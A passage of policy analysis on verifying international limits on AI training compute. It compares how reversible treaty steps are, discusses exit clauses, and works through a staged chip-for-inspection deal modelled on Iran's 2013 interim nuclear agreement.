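| Step | Can the side that took it reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Enforcing states supply chips | They can stop new deliveries at once, but chips already delivered keep working unless they need permission |
| Enforcing states give online access to a model | Yes, at once |
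| Enforcing states hand over a copy of a model | No |
| Enforcing states pay cash | No, unless the money is still in a bank they can reach |
| Target pauses large training runs | Yes, within days or weeks |
| Target admits inspectors | It can expel them, but they keep what they have learned |
| Target deletes a trained model | Only if it has kept a copy, which inspectors may not be able to rule out |
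| Target destroys chips | No, it has to buy or make new ones |

A pause in training is easy to reverse, which should make it easier for a wary government to accept but also makes it less valuable to the enforcing states. No treaty can undo what researchers on either side have learned, such as how to train a model with a third of the computing. Scher observes that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which also makes them hard to protect from thieves.

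The rules for leaving an agreement matter for the same reason. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them lapse. A member could also leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider suddenly getting enough chips to compete.

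Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is short; only about 28 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were shorter. Finke chose it to match the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that members would have time to respond to an outsider. Four months' notice would protect members less against one another, because a member that already had its data centres could begin a large training run on the day its notice expired. Finke would leave out the exit clause if there were no capable outsider. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing threats from terrorists and from states that had not signed it.

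A government is more willing to join an agreement it can easily leave, but the other parties then have less reason to rely on it. For a target state that fears betrayal, the right to leave may be the most believable assurance, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's good faith. That right is worth less the further the state falls behind in AI development.

### A staged exchange, as an illustration

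Suppose a state owns chips equal to 100,000 H100s and has to import any more. The enforcing states are worried about training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which several governments' rules have called for extra scrutiny. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, the state could complete such a run in about 29 days, which is its breakout time. The two sides negotiate an interim deal modelled on Iran's JPOA of 2013.

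| Stage | The target state | The enforcing states |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | Declares its large data centres, lets inspectors count the chips and trains nothing above 10²⁵ FLOP | Deliver 5,000 chips with slow links each month, add no sanctions and train nothing larger than they have already trained |
| Next 12 months | Links no more than 8,000 chips together, and opens its training code and researchers to inspection | Let it rent chips abroad, give it online access to their best models and accept the same inspections |
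| Next five years | Accepts a permanent cap on training | Accept the same cap, end their remaining AI sanctions and keep supplying chips |

In the first stage the state can still train useful models, as Iran could still enrich to 5 per cent. The enforcing states also freeze the size of their own training runs, so the target falls less far behind while it waits. Inspectors only have to count chips and watch for large runs. Checking research, which is harder, comes later.

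Neither side would lose enough to make the trial reckless. If the target leaves after six months, it has gained 30,000 chips that it cannot easily use for frontier training. If the enforcing states leave, the target has lost half a year of larger training runs, but it still has all its chips and can resume work within days.

The second stage helps the enforcing states more. With only 8,000 chips linked together, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a year, the same breakout time that Washington wanted from Iran. Iran reached it by keeping only a quarter of its centrifuges, whereas the target state here would keep all its chips but be allowed to link only about 6 per cent of them. It could secretly reconnect the older chips, so inspectors would have to check the cables as well as the chips. The true breakout time would be the time needed for rewiring plus about a month.

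The enforcing states could make their promised deliveries more credible to the target by signing export licences in advance, to take effect once inspectors had confirmed each stage. Obama did much the same with the sanctions waivers of October 2015. Advance licences would reassure the target less about the last stage, when the enforcing states might have new governments and the target would have gone 18 months without a frontier training run. The shared cap is therefore the most important term in the table and the hardest for the enforcing states to accept.

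Better methods would also weaken the limits while the two sides were still testing each other. If the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of the first stage could achieve what would have taken about 1.7 times as much computing at the beginning. By the end of the second stage, it could achieve what would have taken more than five times as much. Enrichment to 5 per cent, Iran's limit under the JPOA, did not become more dangerous during the agreement, so negotiators could extend the talks twice without changing the limit. Negotiators over AI would have to lower the limit with each extension, or control research much sooner than this plan does.

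The chip deliveries give the target a reason to stay in the deal as long as it needs newer chips and can't get them elsewhere. If Huawei or another supplier could offer chips that were nearly as good, the enforcing states would have to offer something else.
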